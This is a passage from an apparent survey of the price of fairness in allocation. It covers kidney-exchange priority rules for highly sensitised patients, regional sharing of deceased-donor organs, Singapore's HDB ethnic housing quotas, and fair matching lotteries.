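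Limiting an exchange to two-way swaps would avoid any conflict between priority and the number of transplants, but would leave many patients without a kidney. In another of the survey's examples, with 14 pairs, two-way swaps serve 8 patients, and also allowing three-way cycles raises this to 11. Chang and colleagues found a similar difference in 25 pools they drew from the records of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, an American exchange. The largest matchings served an average of 35 patients with two-way swaps alone and 47 when three-way cycles were also allowed.

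With longer cycles, Pareto-efficient matchings can differ in size. Suppose pair 1 can swap only with pair 2, while pairs 2, 3 and 4 can form a three-way cycle. Pair 2 can take part in only one of these exchanges, so the programme can serve either patients 1 and 2 or patients 2, 3 and 4. Both matchings are efficient, since moving from the smaller to the larger would deprive patient 1 of a kidney. If patient 1 is the only highly sensitised patient, giving that patient priority reduces the number of transplants from three to two.

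The fairness rules again give different lotteries over the two matchings. Leximin selects each matching half the time, for an expected 2.5 transplants. Nash welfare selects the three-way cycle two thirds of the time, for an expected 2.67, and the utilitarian rule always selects it, for 3.

Chang and colleagues prove that if cycles have at most three pairs, a programme can include any one pair that belongs to some cycle while serving at most three fewer patients overall. In the worst case, the pair needs two partners who are already in separate three-way cycles. Breaking up those cycles leaves four other patients without a kidney and provides one for the included patient. With cycles of up to L pairs, the same argument gives a limit of (L − 1)² − 1. These limits apply to one patient at a time, so including a whole class of patients can reduce the total by more.

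### Three rules for favouring a class

Let u_H(M) be the total utility of highly sensitised patients in matching M, and u_L(M) that of all other patients. Dickerson and colleagues proposed two rules, which use the floor and the class weight introduced with the two posts. With a floor at a share α of the class's maximum, the lexicographic rule maximises

u_α(M) = u_H(M) + u_L(M) if u_H(M) ≥ α · max u_H, and 0 otherwise.

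When α is 1, the rule first serves sensitised patients as well as possible and considers everyone else only to choose between the matchings that remain. The weighted rule instead adds a bonus, β, to every transplant for a sensitised patient:

u_β(M) = (1 + β) · u_H(M) + u_L(M).

McElfresh and Dickerson added a third rule, which limits the loss in total utility. They adapted it from a formula that John Hooker and Paul Williams published in 2012 for combining maximin with the utilitarian rule. For two classes with utilities u_1 and u_2, the Hooker–Williams score is 2 · min(u_1, u_2) + Δ if the gap between the classes is at most Δ, and u_1 + u_2 if it is larger. Maximin therefore applies when the classes are close, and the utilitarian rule applies when they are far apart. Adding Δ makes the two expressions equal when the gap is exactly Δ.

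In kidney exchange, the class to favour is known in advance, so McElfresh and Dickerson replaced the minimum with the utility of sensitised patients:

| Gap between the classes | Score u_Δ(M) |
|---|---|
| u_L exceeds u_H by more than Δ | u_H + u_L − Δ |
| At most Δ | 2 · u_H |
| u_H exceeds u_L by more than Δ | u_H + u_L + Δ |

If several matchings within the gap have the same score, the rule chooses the one that is best for other patients. This hybrid replaces a stricter version, which could choose a Pareto-dominated matching.

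In the four-pair example, the two-way swap gives each class 1, and the three-way cycle gives sensitised patients 0 and the others 3. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Chooses the two-way swap if | Guarantee for sensitised patients | Largest possible share of total utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | α > 0 | A share α of their maximum | Can approach 100% |
| Weighted | β > 1 | None | β/(1 + β) |
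| Hybrid | Δ > 1 | None | 2Δ/u(M*) |

The limit for the hybrid rule holds because its score never differs from total utility by more than Δ, so a matching that scores higher than M* can have a total at most 2Δ lower. Under the weighted rule, the chosen matching scores at least u(M*), and its score is at most 1 + β times its total, so its total is at least u(M*)/(1 + β). A bonus of 50% therefore reduces total utility by at most a third.

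The lexicographic rule has no such limit. McElfresh and Dickerson prove that for any positive α, some pools have a price of fairness of at least (L − 2)/L, where L is the longest cycle allowed. The four-pair example reaches this value for L = 3. If chains can have up to R transplants, the price of fairness can be at least (R − 1)/R. For example, an altruistic donor could either start a chain of 20 transplants or give a kidney to one sensitised patient whose own donor can't help anyone. Choosing the sensitised patient would reduce the number of transplants by 95%. The weighted rule has the same worst cases if its bonus is large enough.

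With two classes, all three rules choose matchings that are efficient in class totals, provided the bonus and total utility give every patient a positive weight. The hybrid rule can choose an inefficient matching when there are three or more classes. For three classes, its score is three times the favoured class's utility if the gap between the best-off and worst-off classes is at most Δ. If the gap is larger, the score is the total utility, plus Δ for each class that gets less than the favoured class and minus Δ for each class that gets more.

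Suppose Δ is 2 and the classes get 5, 3 and 5, with the favoured class first. The gap is 2, so the score is 15. If the third class could get 6 without affecting anyone else, the gap would be 3 and the score would fall to 5 + (3 + 2) + (6 − 2) = 14. The rule would therefore exclude a transplant that harmed nobody. This example contradicts McElfresh and Dickerson's statement that at least one top-scoring matching is always Pareto-efficient.

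### What American exchanges use

The weighted rule is closest to what programmes do. Dickerson and colleagues, who worked with UNOS, report that in its system as of 2013, a committee of doctors and policymakers awarded points to each possible transplant, with extra points for highly sensitised patients. An algorithm then found the matching with the most points. Chang and colleagues (2026) also describe exchanges as weighting transplants by medical factors and the patient's waiting time.

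Weights are also more practical than a floor. Listing every possible cycle and chain would take too much memory in all but small pools, so the software generates them as needed. A programme can add a bonus to the weights in advance and run the same software. A floor applies to the whole matching at once, which makes it much harder to determine which cycles are worth adding.

### A small cost in large pools

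To estimate how much priority for hard-to-match patients reduces total utility, Dickerson and colleagues analysed a large random pool with cycles of up to three pairs and no chains. People with blood type O can give to anyone but receive only from O donors. People with type AB can receive from anyone but give only to AB patients. People with type A or B can receive from their own type or from O. Even when blood types are compatible, each match has a fixed chance of tissue rejection, which is higher for sensitised patients.

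The hardest pairs to match have an O patient and an AB donor. Their mirror image is a pair with an AB patient and an O donor, which needs the exchange only because of tissue rejection. The largest matching uses each of these O donors in a three-way cycle:

1. The O donor gives to an O patient who has an A donor.
2. The A donor gives to an A patient who has an AB donor.
3. The AB donor gives to the original AB patient.

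To help an O patient with an AB donor, the programme must replace this cycle with a direct swap between the two mirror-image pairs. Two patients then receive kidneys instead of three, so each such swap means one fewer transplant in total. In a large enough pool, sensitised patients with any other combination of blood types can get a kidney with almost no reduction in the total, because there are enough mirror-image pairs to swap with.

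The price of fairness therefore depends on how many sensitised O patients have AB donors. Dickerson and colleagues prove that this price is at most 2/33, or about 6%, even under strict priority. They assume that the average chance of tissue rejection is below 40%, and that O is the most common blood type and AB the rarest. With American blood type frequencies, the limit is about 1.5%, mainly because only about 4% of people have type AB.

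McElfresh and Dickerson added altruistic donors and chains to this model. They found that the limit on the price of fairness never rises above 2/33, and that the price is zero once there is more than one altruistic donor for every eight pairs. With that many, altruistic donors with blood types A and B can serve the patients in the second step of the cycle, which leaves the O donors free to help the hardest-to-match pairs. However, McElfresh and Dickerson say that altruistic donors often make up less than 1% of a real pool, so the zero-price result has little practical use.

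### Higher costs in real pools

Dickerson and colleagues also applied strict priority to the pools from the first 73 matching runs of the UNOS exchange, from October 2010 to August 2013. They compared the results with the matchings that had the most UNOS points:

| Loss from strict priority | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points | 2.76% | 19.04% |
| Share of patients matched | 4.09% | 33.33% |
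| Number of patients matched | 0.55 | 4 |

About half of the runs had no loss. The large percentages are partly due to the average run matching fewer than ten patients. The points already favoured sensitised patients, so 2.76% is the loss from raising their priority from some to absolute.

Prioritising hard-to-match patients reduces the total number of transplants more in real pools than the theory predicts, because real pools are sparse, meaning that few pairs are compatible. In a dense pool, a programme that moves someone into a different cycle can easily find new partners for the patients left behind. In a sparse pool, a sensitised patient may have only one possible donor, and the patients who lose their places may have no alternative. The pools that Chang and colleagues drew from real records had about 2,400 compatible links among 200 pairs and 10 altruistic donors, compared with about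 9,200 in simulated pools of the same size.

Sensitised patients' lack of options is not enough by itself to make priority for them reduce the total number of transplants. Dickerson and colleagues also simulated pools without blood types, in which sensitised patients had few possible donors but everyone else had many. Strict priority did not reduce the total except in the smallest pools, because the other patients were so easy to rematch.

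Giving priority to sensitised patients loses more transplants when proposed transplants can fall through. Most of the transplants that the software proposes never take place, because further tests rule out the donor, someone falls ill or the patient finds a kidney elsewhere. One failure stops the whole cycle. If each transplant has a 30% chance of going ahead, independently of the others, a two-way swap succeeds 9% of the time and produces 0.18 transplants on average. A three-way cycle succeeds 2.7% of the time and produces 0.081. Under these assumptions, replacing a two-way swap with a three-way cycle to reach a sensitised patient reduces the expected number of transplants by 55%, even though the three-way cycle includes one more transplant.

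When the UNOS simulations allowed success rates to vary widely between transplants, strict priority eliminated nearly all the expected benefit in some runs, because the rule had to include any transplant that gave a sensitised patient a chance, however small. A programme can reduce this problem by setting the floor in terms of expected transplants, but strict priority can still give up several likely transplants for one unlikely one.

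McElfresh and Dickerson tested all three rules on 314 UNOS pools from 2010 to 2016, with success rates from 10% to 100% and chain limits from 0 to 20. A floor of 10% always gave sensitised patients at least a tenth of their maximum, but the worst-case loss in total utility rose steadily as the success rate fell. With Δ at 10% of the highest possible total, the hybrid rule kept the loss within its guaranteed limit of 20%, but in the worst cases with low success rates it gave sensitised patients nothing. A programme can guarantee sensitised patients a minimum or limit the loss in total utility, but in some pools it can't do both.

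### Equal chances across race and sex

Sensitisation is a medical category, but it overlaps with legally protected characteristics. Pregnancy can make women more sensitised, for example, and blood type frequencies differ between ethnic groups. Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, argue that a programme should not simply equalise the overall match rates of men and women, because it would then have to match a larger number of highly sensitised women, possibly at the expense of highly sensitised men.

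They propose comparing groups only within the same level of sensitisation. The programme draws a matching by lottery, which gives each patient a certain chance of a kidney. At each level j, the average chance may differ between the two groups by at most a set amount, l_j:

|average chance in group 0 − average chance in group 1| ≤ l_j.

The programme maximises expected total utility subject to this constraint. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting l_j to 0.5 divided by the number of patients in either the smaller or the larger group. Using the larger group gives a stronger constraint.

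In large random pools, this rule causes almost no loss of total utility if the groups have similar blood types. The loss is zero in an example with 80% white and 20% African American patients, and below 1% in another with 90% white and 10% Asian American patients. Zhang and colleagues also simulated pools of 100 pairs, in which 80 patients were white and 20 were not. The stronger constraint reduced total utility by about 6.3% and the weaker one by about 0.7%.

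The small size of the groups is part of the problem. Each simulated pool had eight highly sensitised white patients and two highly sensitised non-white patients. If neither non-white patient had a compatible donor, the eight white patients' average chance of a transplant could be at most 25% under the weaker constraint and 6.25% under the stronger one. The programme would have to cancel possible transplants even if nobody else could use the kidneys. Like other parity constraints, this one can therefore lead to a Pareto-dominated result.

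The criterion does not protect sensitised patients as a class either. A programme that never matched any of them would treat both groups equally at that level. Helping sensitised patients would also require a floor or bonus.

### Fair lotteries with cycles and chains

Many matchings may tie for the largest number of transplants, and the software normally returns only one of them. Arbitrary details, such as the order of the data, can affect which patients that matching includes. Chang and colleagues choose among the largest matchings by lottery, so they can make patients' chances more equal without reducing the number of transplants.

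Finding a largest matching is NP-hard once three-way cycles are possible, but existing software solves typical cases quickly. Chang and colleagues show how to use that software to build a fair lottery over matchings. The method starts with a few matchings and finds the best probabilities for them. It then gives more weight to patients whose chances are still low, uses the software to find the matching with the highest weight, and adds that matching to the lottery. It repeats these steps until no new matching would improve the lottery. For any concave fairness measure, a related method gets as close as desired to the best possible lottery, and the number of calls to the software grows only polynomially with the size of the pool.

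In tests on the 25 pools from the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, the leximin lottery gave patients whom the ordinary software almost never included about a one-in-five chance of a kidney. The tests allowed cycles of up to three pairs and chains of any length, and each pool took about ten seconds on a laptop.

Shuffling the order of the software's variables and constraints each time did almost as well. Compared with shuffling, leximin moved only 2.7% of the total chance of a transplant to the patients least likely to get one. In simulations where new pairs arrived every month, fair lotteries also reduced waiting times, and shuffling was again about as good. Shuffling is therefore an easy first step for a programme that doesn't want to change its matching rule.

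These lotteries give no chance of a match to patients who are not in any of the largest matchings. To include them, the programme must sometimes accept a smaller matching. In about half of the 25 pools, serving at most one patient fewer was enough to give everyone in a two-way or three-way cycle a chance.

### Sensitised patients and urgent patients

The discussion so far has treated each matching as a single event. In practice, patients join and leave continually, and someone who isn't matched this month may get a kidney next month if they survive. A programme may therefore want to give priority to patients who are close to death, and these are often not the most sensitised patients.

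Gao (2019), in *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, compares putting sensitised patients first with putting urgent patients first. Gao uses the large-pool model without chains to estimate how many patients die or leave because of the priority rule, assuming that 35% of unmatched urgent patients and 25% of other unmatched patients are lost in each period. After ten periods, putting urgent patients first reduces the loss by an estimated 9.18%.

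That percentage does not follow from Gao's formula. With n new pairs per period, the stated inputs give a difference of 0.0105n between the two programmes, as Gao reports. But they give a loss of 0.0164n when sensitised patients come first, whereas Gao reports 0.114n. The reduction should therefore be about 64%.

Neither percentage is a good guide to policy. Gao compares upper limits on the losses rather than actual losses, and bases the death rates on rough assumptions. The result also depends on how many patients are in each class. The model assumes that 30% of new patients are highly sensitised but only 14% are urgent, so putting urgent patients first displaces fewer people. The comparison does show that a rule that seems to cause little loss in a single matching can still lead to more deaths over time if it displaces patients who cannot wait.

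### Sharing deceased donors' organs between regions

Organs from deceased donors raise a similar problem, with regions as the classes. If each region keeps its own waiting list, it may have to discard an organ that is compatible with a patient elsewhere but with no local patient. A shared list avoids this waste, but regions with many donors may fear losing organs to regions with more patients. The United States has replaced fixed regions with a system based on distance, and some people object to organs leaving areas such as the Midwest.

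Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models this as a queue. Patients and organs arrive at random, patients leave if they wait too long, and a programme must use each organ immediately or discard it. Each waiting patient is compatible with a given organ with probability ρ. With n patients waiting, the chance that at least one can use the organ is

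1 − (1 − ρ)^n.

Suppose ρ, the chance that a given patient can use a given organ, is 0.3, and two regions each have two patients waiting. A region on its own can use an organ 51% of the time, but a shared list of four patients raises this to 76%. The gain comes from organs that would otherwise go unused, so sharing need not leave any region worse off.

A utilitarian programme may still leave one region worse off than it would be alone. If every patient counts equally, each organ goes to the compatible patient who would gain the most from it, wherever they live. A region with many donors and few patients may then send away more organs than it receives. This result is Pareto-efficient, but it is not a Pareto improvement on separate regional lists, and the region would have a reason to leave.

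Okada therefore looks for the policy with the highest total utility among those that leave every region at least as well off as it would be alone. To find it, the programme can give each class of patients, defined by region and medical type, a welfare weight w. The class's priority score is

w · v / λ,

where v is the benefit of a transplant and λ is the rate at which patients in that class join the list. Each organ goes to the compatible patient with the highest score. If patients in all classes leave the list at the same rate, this maximises weighted utility for any choice of weights.

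Different weights produce different priority lists, and mixtures of these lists cover every efficient outcome. Okada's algorithm finds a mixture that comes as close as desired to the best total while meeting every region's minimum almost exactly. The programme can implement the mixture with one fixed list. A lottery assigns patients to a tier of the list when they register, and priority involves no randomness after that.

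The model assumes a single type of organ and the same chance of compatibility for every patient, which is not true of real transplants. The algorithm may not work without these assumptions. But sharing can still benefit some regions without harming any, because a programme could offer each organ locally first and send it elsewhere only if no local patient could use it.

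## Public housing in Singapore: ethnic quotas and their cost

About 80% of Singapore's population lives in public housing, according to gov.sg's *HDB’s Ethnic Integration Policy* (2020). The Housing and Development Board (HDB) sells new flats at subsidised prices, and owners can later resell them. Since 1989, the Ethnic Integration Policy has limited the share of flats that each ethnic group may occupy in every block and neighbourhood. These limits apply to minorities as well as the majority, unlike the school quotas in Kojima's example.

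### The limits

HDB mixed ethnic groups when it first allocated flats, but resales gradually undid this. In 1989 the minister S. Dhanabalan told parliament that Malays had bought 55% of the flats in the Bedok and Tampines zone, as Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *The Price of Diversity in Assignment Problems*, report. SG101's *HDB Ethnic Integration Policy (1989)*, a government history page, gives the original neighbourhood limits as 84% for Chinese households, 22% for Malays, and 10% for Indians and others. In 2010 HDB raised both limits for Indians and others by two percentage points, according to SISV's *HDB Recent Policy Announcements*, a summary by Singapore's surveyors' institute. The limits then stood as follows:

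| Group | Share of residents in 2010 | Limit per block | Limit per neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 74.1% | 87% | 84% |
| Malay | 13.4% | 25% | 22% |
| Indian and others | 12.5% | 15% | 12% |

*Breaking News* (2024) reported that HDB no longer lists the percentages on its website. Buyers and sellers check individual blocks through an online service instead.

The block limits add up to 127%, so the ethnic mix can vary between blocks. Singapore's Ministry of National Development (2021) told parliament that the limits are higher than each group's share of the population. However, the 12% neighbourhood limit for Indians and others is slightly below their 12.5% share in the 2010 census. This may be because the limits are percentages of households, while the census figure is a percentage of people.

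When a group reaches its limit in a block, its members can buy flats there only from owners in the same group. In a block at the Chinese limit, for example, a Chinese buyer can buy from a Chinese owner but not from a Malay owner. A household with more than one ethnicity chooses which group to count towards and keeps that choice until it sells the flat.

In 1989, 24.4% of blocks had reached at least one ethnic limit. *Tracking Ethnic Integration Policy* (Leong, 2026) puts the share at 27.9% in 2016 and 30.8% in 2025. In 2025, about 15% of blocks were at the Chinese limit and 10.3% were at the Malay limit. The ministry cites such figures as evidence that Singapore still needs the policy. They show that the limits often prevent sales, but not how segregated the blocks would be without the limits.

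### Who bears the cost

The limits hurt some sellers more than others. A minority seller in a block at the Chinese limit loses about three quarters of potential buyers, while a Chinese seller in a block at the Malay limit loses a much smaller share. Leong finds that minority sellers in estates such as Bishan and Queenstown take longer to find a buyer and that some accept prices well below market.

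The ministry points out that the seller's loss may be the buyer's gain. A lower price transfers money from one household to another, so a measure of total utility may barely change. The owners who lose most are those who bought before their block reached a limit and now have to sell at the lower price.

Owners can ask HDB to waive the limits, though each waiver moves a block further from the intended mix. HDB received 411 appeals in 2022 and had granted 128 of them by March 2023 (Tang, 2023, *One third of ethnic integration housing policy appeals succeeded in 2022*). Of the successful appeals, 92 came from Indian and other owners, 29 from Malay owners and 7 from Chinese owners.

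Since 2022 HDB has also offered to buy flats from some owners who cannot sell at a reasonable price. It resells these flats at a subsidy, so the scheme moves part of the cost from the seller to the public. Buyers must still fit the ethnic proportions at the time, according to the Ministry of National Development's *More Support for Flat Owners Constrained by the Ethnic Integration Policy*. Leong says nobody has yet evaluated the scheme's effect.

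### A model of the quotas

Benabbou and colleagues model the sale of new flats with n applicants, divided into ethnic groups, and m flats, divided into blocks. Applicant i values flat j at u(i, j), which is never negative. Each applicant gets at most one flat, each flat goes to at most one applicant, and at most λ_pq applicants from group p may get flats in block q. The planner knows all the utilities and looks for the assignment with the highest total utility within these limits.

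A standard algorithm solves this in polynomial time without the caps, but once they are added, deciding whether some assignment reaches a given total utility is NP-complete. The proof starts from a known hard problem in which each possible pairing of a left-hand and a right-hand point has a colour and a profit. The aim is to choose pairings that share no points, reach a target profit and respect a cap on each colour.

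Benabbou and colleagues represent each possible pairing as an applicant whose ethnic group is the pairing's colour. The first block has one flat for each right-hand point. An applicant values that flat at the pairing's profit if the pairing uses the point. The second block has no effective ethnic caps. For each left-hand point with d possible pairings, it has d − 1 flats, which those d applicants value very highly. Any optimal assignment fills the second block, so at most one applicant per left-hand point remains for the first. The applicants in the first block then correspond to pairings that share no points, and the block's ethnic caps are the colour caps.

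The correspondence also works in reverse. If each applicant–flat pair gets a colour for its combination of group and block, an existing polynomial-time algorithm for the colour problem finds an assignment with at least half the maximum total utility. Half is a weak guarantee for a housing authority, but commercial optimisation software solved the simulated cases below exactly.

The problem also becomes easy if all members of an ethnic group place the same value on any given flat, or if each applicant values all flats in a block equally. In the first case, the planner can treat the assignment as a flow from groups to blocks to flats, because it does not matter which members of a group fill its places. The link from group p to block q carries at most λ_pq households. A similar network works in the second case, because it does not matter which flat in a block each applicant gets.

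### Two limits on the loss

Benabbou and colleagues define the price of diversity as the highest total utility without caps divided by the highest total utility with them. This ratio is at most 1/α, where α is the smallest cap as a share of its block. Singapore's smallest block cap is 15%, so the ratio is at most 1/0.15, or about 6.67. The price of fairness, the share of total utility lost to the caps, is therefore at most 85%.

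The proof starts with the best assignment without caps. Wherever a group exceeds its cap in a block, the proof removes the members who value their flats least until the group meets the cap. The group had at most all the flats in the block, so keeping 15% of those flats for the members who value theirs most preserves at least 15% of the group's utility there. The loss reaches the limit if only applicants in the Indian and Others category value one block, there are enough of them to fill it, and nobody values a flat in any other block.

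Rounding can raise the maximum possible loss. In a block of ten flats, a 15% quota allows only one Indian or other household, so the maximum rises to 90%.

A second limit takes account of how evenly the best uncapped assignment treats the groups. Let β be the lowest average utility of any group divided by the average for all applicants. If β is 1, each group's share of total utility equals its share of the applicants. Singapore's caps then preserve at least

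0.87 × 0.741 + 0.25 × 0.134 + 0.15 × 0.125 ≈ 0.70

of the total, so the loss is at most 30%. For lower values of β, the caps preserve at least 0.70β. If one group gets half the average utility, for example, this limits the loss to about 65%. The limit is much better than 85% when groups do similarly well without caps, but it doesn't show how a loss would be divided between them.

### Simulated flats and applicants

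To estimate typical losses, Benabbou and colleagues simulated the sale of 1,350 real flats in nine developments that HDB advertised in 2017. They used 1,350 or 3,000 applicants, with ethnic proportions and average salaries from the 2010 census. They had no data on how much people valued particular flats, so they tried four assumptions:

| What applicants value | How preferences relate to ethnicity | Loss from the caps |
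|---|---|---|
| Being near a place of their own | No relation | Almost none |
| Being near a place their whole group shares | Very strong relation | Larger |
| A development within a set distance of a chosen area | Choices follow where each group lives | Almost none |
| A monthly cost close to a third of salary | Groups differ in average salary | Almost none |

Ethnic caps reduce total utility only slightly when members of every group want flats in every block, because few groups then reach a cap. They reduce it more when a whole group wants to live in the same place, which is also when there is the most segregation for the policy to prevent. Benabbou and colleagues think actual preferences fall somewhere between these two cases.

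They also simulated a simple version of HDB's lottery, in which applicants choose flats in random order but can't choose one in a block where their group's quota is full. With 1,350 applicants, the lottery achieved at least 84% of the highest total utility possible without caps when each applicant had their own preferred places, and at least 79% when each group shared them. When utility depended on salary, it achieved 98% if everyone in a group earned the same, but only 35% if salaries within a group varied by a few dollars. In the 35% case, the caps alone barely reduced the total, and nearly all the loss came from ignoring how strongly people preferred particular flats.

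The caps can help individuals as well as exclude them. Suppose a block has 100 flats and 104 people choose before a Chinese applicant. Without caps, all the flats may be taken before the applicant's turn. If 40 of those people are Malay, the 25% cap on Malay households excludes 15 of them, and the Chinese applicant can get a flat.

If people have strict preferences, the lottery is Pareto-efficient among assignments that respect the caps, for much the same reason as top trading cycles in school choice. It may not be efficient among all possible assignments, since a flat can stay empty while someone whose group has reached its cap wants it. Whether integration justifies that loss is a separate question, and Benabbou and colleagues say their calculations are not a moral judgment against quotas.

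### When fairness between groups is free

The caps control where each group lives, but a planner might care only about how many people from each group get a home. Castera, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2024) study this simpler case in *The Price of Fairness in Bipartite Matching*, an early version of *The Price of Opportunity Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems*. In their model, each person either accepts or rejects each place, and every accepted placement has the same value.

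Suppose three people from class A and two from class B want one of four flats. Anyone in A would accept flats 1, 2 and 3, and anyone in B would accept flats 3 and 4. In this diagram, ○ marks a feasible result, ● a Pareto-efficient one and × an impossible one:

| | 0 from A | 1 from A | 2 from A | 3 from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from B | ○ | ○ | ● | × |
| 1 from B | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● |
| 0 from B | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |

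The efficient results are (2, 2) and (3, 1), with A's number first, and both house four people. If lotteries are allowed, the feasible region for expected numbers has corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 2), and its efficient edge is the line from (3, 1) to (2, 2).

Three inequalities describe the region: A gets at most 3 places, B at most 2, and both together at most 4. With more classes, each set of classes has one such inequality, which limits the set's total to the most it could get if nobody else applied. Castera and colleagues prove that the region is a polymatroid. So if one feasible result houses more people than another, some class with fewer places in the smaller result can gain a place there without any class losing one.

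The proof resembles the one for two-way kidney swaps. Moving people along a path that alternates between the two matchings houses one more person, and everyone who had a flat still has one.

For example, suppose two members of A have flats 1 and 3 and a member of B has flat 4. The other member of B cannot move in, because flat 3 is taken. If its occupant moves to flat 2, the second member of B can have flat 3, and the result improves from (2, 1) to (2, 2).

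Any result below the maximum total can therefore be improved without harming anyone, so every Pareto-efficient result has the maximum total. The leximin result is always efficient, so its price of fairness is zero. To find it with lotteries, the planner raises every class's expected number of places at the same rate. When a set of classes reaches its joint limit, the planner fixes their numbers and continues with the rest. In the example, the process stops at (2, 2).

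Another rule that doesn't reduce total utility gives classes priority in a random order. If A goes first, the result is (3, 1), and if B goes first, it is (2, 2), so the average is (2.5, 1.5). On average, each class receives its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory that credits each participant with its average contribution over all possible orders.

### What stricter equality can cost

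Leximin lets one class do better than another if this takes nothing from the worse-off class. Opportunity fairness is stricter and gives every class the same fraction of the places it could get if no other class applied. In the example, A could get 3 places on its own and B could get 2. A lottery that chooses (2, 2) with probability 60% and (3, 1) with probability 40% gives each class 80% of its maximum on average, or (2.4, 1.6), and still houses four people. Without lotteries, only the empty matching is opportunity fair.

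With two classes and lotteries, opportunity fairness never reduces the total number of people housed. Both classes get the same fraction of the most housing each could get alone. As this fraction rises from zero, neither class reaches its own maximum before 100%, so only the limit on the overall total can stop the rise earlier. If it does, no other matching houses more people.

With three or more classes, opportunity fairness can hold one class back without helping the others. Suppose 100 flats suit only class A, while B and C compete for another 10. Each class has enough members to fill every flat that suits it, so the most that A, B and C could each get is 100, 10 and 10. Opportunity fairness gives every class the same share of its maximum. B and C cannot both get more than half of theirs, so A is also limited to half. This houses 50, 5 and 5 people and leaves 50 flats empty, although members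 of A want them. Leximin would house 100, 5 and 5, so opportunity fairness reduces the total from 110 to 60, a loss of 45%.

Castera and colleagues prove that with K classes and lotteries, the highest total is at most K − 1 times the highest opportunity-fair total. The price of fairness is therefore at most (K − 2)/(K − 1), which is 50% for three classes and 67% for four. This limit holds for any number of people or places, and no lower limit holds in general. If every class could get the same number of places on its own, the limit falls to 25% for three classes and 33% for four.

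Fairness reduces total utility most when some classes compete heavily with each other while others face little competition. Castera and colleagues find that in large random markets, fairness almost certainly causes no loss if acceptable places are so rare that people rarely compete, or so common that nearly everyone has many options.

Equal match rates can be more wasteful because they depend on the size of each class rather than on how many flats its members could get. If three more people joined B in the four-flat example but would accept none of the flats, at most 40% of B's members could get one. Applying the same rate to A would limit it to an expected 1.2 flats and reduce the total from 4 to 3.2. Opportunity fairness would still permit a total of 4.

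### Where the free result fails

The result that leximin loses no total utility assumes that every placement has equal value. In the example with two posts, (10, 2) and (6, 5) are both efficient, but leximin picks (6, 5), which lowers the total from 12 to 11. Castera and colleagues note that the polymatroid structure disappears when utility depends on the individual or the pairing.

Caps by block can also destroy it, even if every home has the same value. Suppose class A consists of a1 and a2, class B consists of b1 to b4, and each block may house at most one member of each class:

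| Flat | Block | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | a1 |
| 2 | North | a2, b1 |
| 3 | South | a1, b2 |
| 4 | East | b3 |
| 5 | West | b4 |

Without the caps, leximin houses both members of A in the north block and three members of B, filling all five flats. With the caps, housing both members of A requires putting a2 in flat 2 and a1 in flat 3. This displaces b1 and b2 and leaves flat 1 empty, so the result is (2, 2). Housing only a1 from A, in flat 1, leaves room for all four members of B, so the result is (1, 4).

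Both results are Pareto-efficient within the caps, but (2, 2) houses four people and (1, 4) houses five. Leximin chooses (2, 2), so its price of fairness is now 20%. A lottery between the two would not reduce this loss, because any chance of (1, 4) lowers A's expected number of people housed below 2.

The conflict arises because some people accept one flat in a block and reject another. If everyone accepted or rejected whole blocks, the planner could represent the caps as limits in a flow network. Rerouting the flow to house another person would never remove someone already housed, so every efficient result would again have the same total. Singapore's applicants also care about size, price and floor, so this condition is unlikely to hold exactly.

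### Fair lotteries for individuals

A matching that is fair between classes may still favour some members of a class over others. *Fair-by-design matching* compares individuals' chances of getting a place instead. A lottery is maximin-fair if nobody's chance can rise without lowering the chance of someone whose chance is no higher. This is the same as applying leximin to everyone's chances.

*Fair-by-design matching* gives an example with four people and three jobs. Only one person can do job 1. Two others can each do job 2 or job 3, and the last can do only job 3. A lottery can give everyone a two-thirds chance of getting a job, but only by leaving job 1 empty a third of the time. The maximin-fair lottery always fills job 1 and gives the other three people a two-thirds chance each.

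Choosing in random order, as in HDB's lottery, is less even. If the two flexible people pick between jobs 2 and 3 at random, each gets a job 75% of the time, while the person who can do only job 3 gets it 50% of the time. Everyone has an equal chance of choosing first, but going first is worth more to someone with few alternatives.

Maximin-fair lotteries do not reduce total utility here because the sets of people that a matching can serve have the same structure as before, with each person treated as a separate class. Among all Pareto-efficient lotteries, they also have the smallest gap between the best and worst chances of being matched. The algorithm can process networks with tens of millions of people and places in a few minutes.

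*Individual Fairness under Group Fairness Constraints in Bipartite Matching* (Panda, Louis and Nimbhorkar) combines such lotteries with quotas. Every matching the lottery can select must respect a cap for each group at each place, and sometimes a minimum. The planner can also guarantee each person a minimum chance of getting one of their top choices. For example, every household might have at least a 30% chance of getting one of its three favourite blocks, while every possible draw meets the ethnic limits.

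If each person belongs to only one group, Panda and colleagues' algorithm either finds such a lottery in polynomial time or shows that none exists. People in this model choose between whole places, such as blocks, which avoids the difficulty with individual flats. If groups can overlap, even finding the largest matching within the caps is NP-hard, so the paper offers approximations that may give people lower chances than the planner requested.

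### Rising costs instead of fixed quotas

A fixed quota admits households from a group without penalty up to a limit, then bars any more. *Group Fair Matchings using Convex Cost Functions* replaces this hard limit with a cost for each group at each place. The cost function is convex, so each additional household from the same group adds at least as much cost as the one before. The planner sets a minimum total utility and looks for the lowest-cost assignment that meets it.

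Suppose 12 households from one group will live in two large blocks, and a block with n of them carries a penalty of n². An even split has a total penalty of 6² + 6² = 72, while a split of 10 and 2 has a penalty of 104. If every household values the first block at 2 and the second at 1, the highest total utility is 24, with all 12 in the first block. The even split gives 18, so it is allowed if the planner requires at least 75% of the highest total. If the planner requires 90%, at least ten households must live in the first block, which raises the penalty to at least 104.

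A fixed cap of six would keep the even split however much the households preferred the first block, so total utility could fall. The cost-based rule instead guarantees a total utility and lets the mix vary. Costs could also help an authority deal with hardship, because it could weigh a sale that takes a block slightly over its target instead of having to refuse it or grant a waiver.

The paper gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for groups that do not overlap, and an exact algorithm for the case where all utilities are equal. When groups can overlap freely, the problem is computationally hard.

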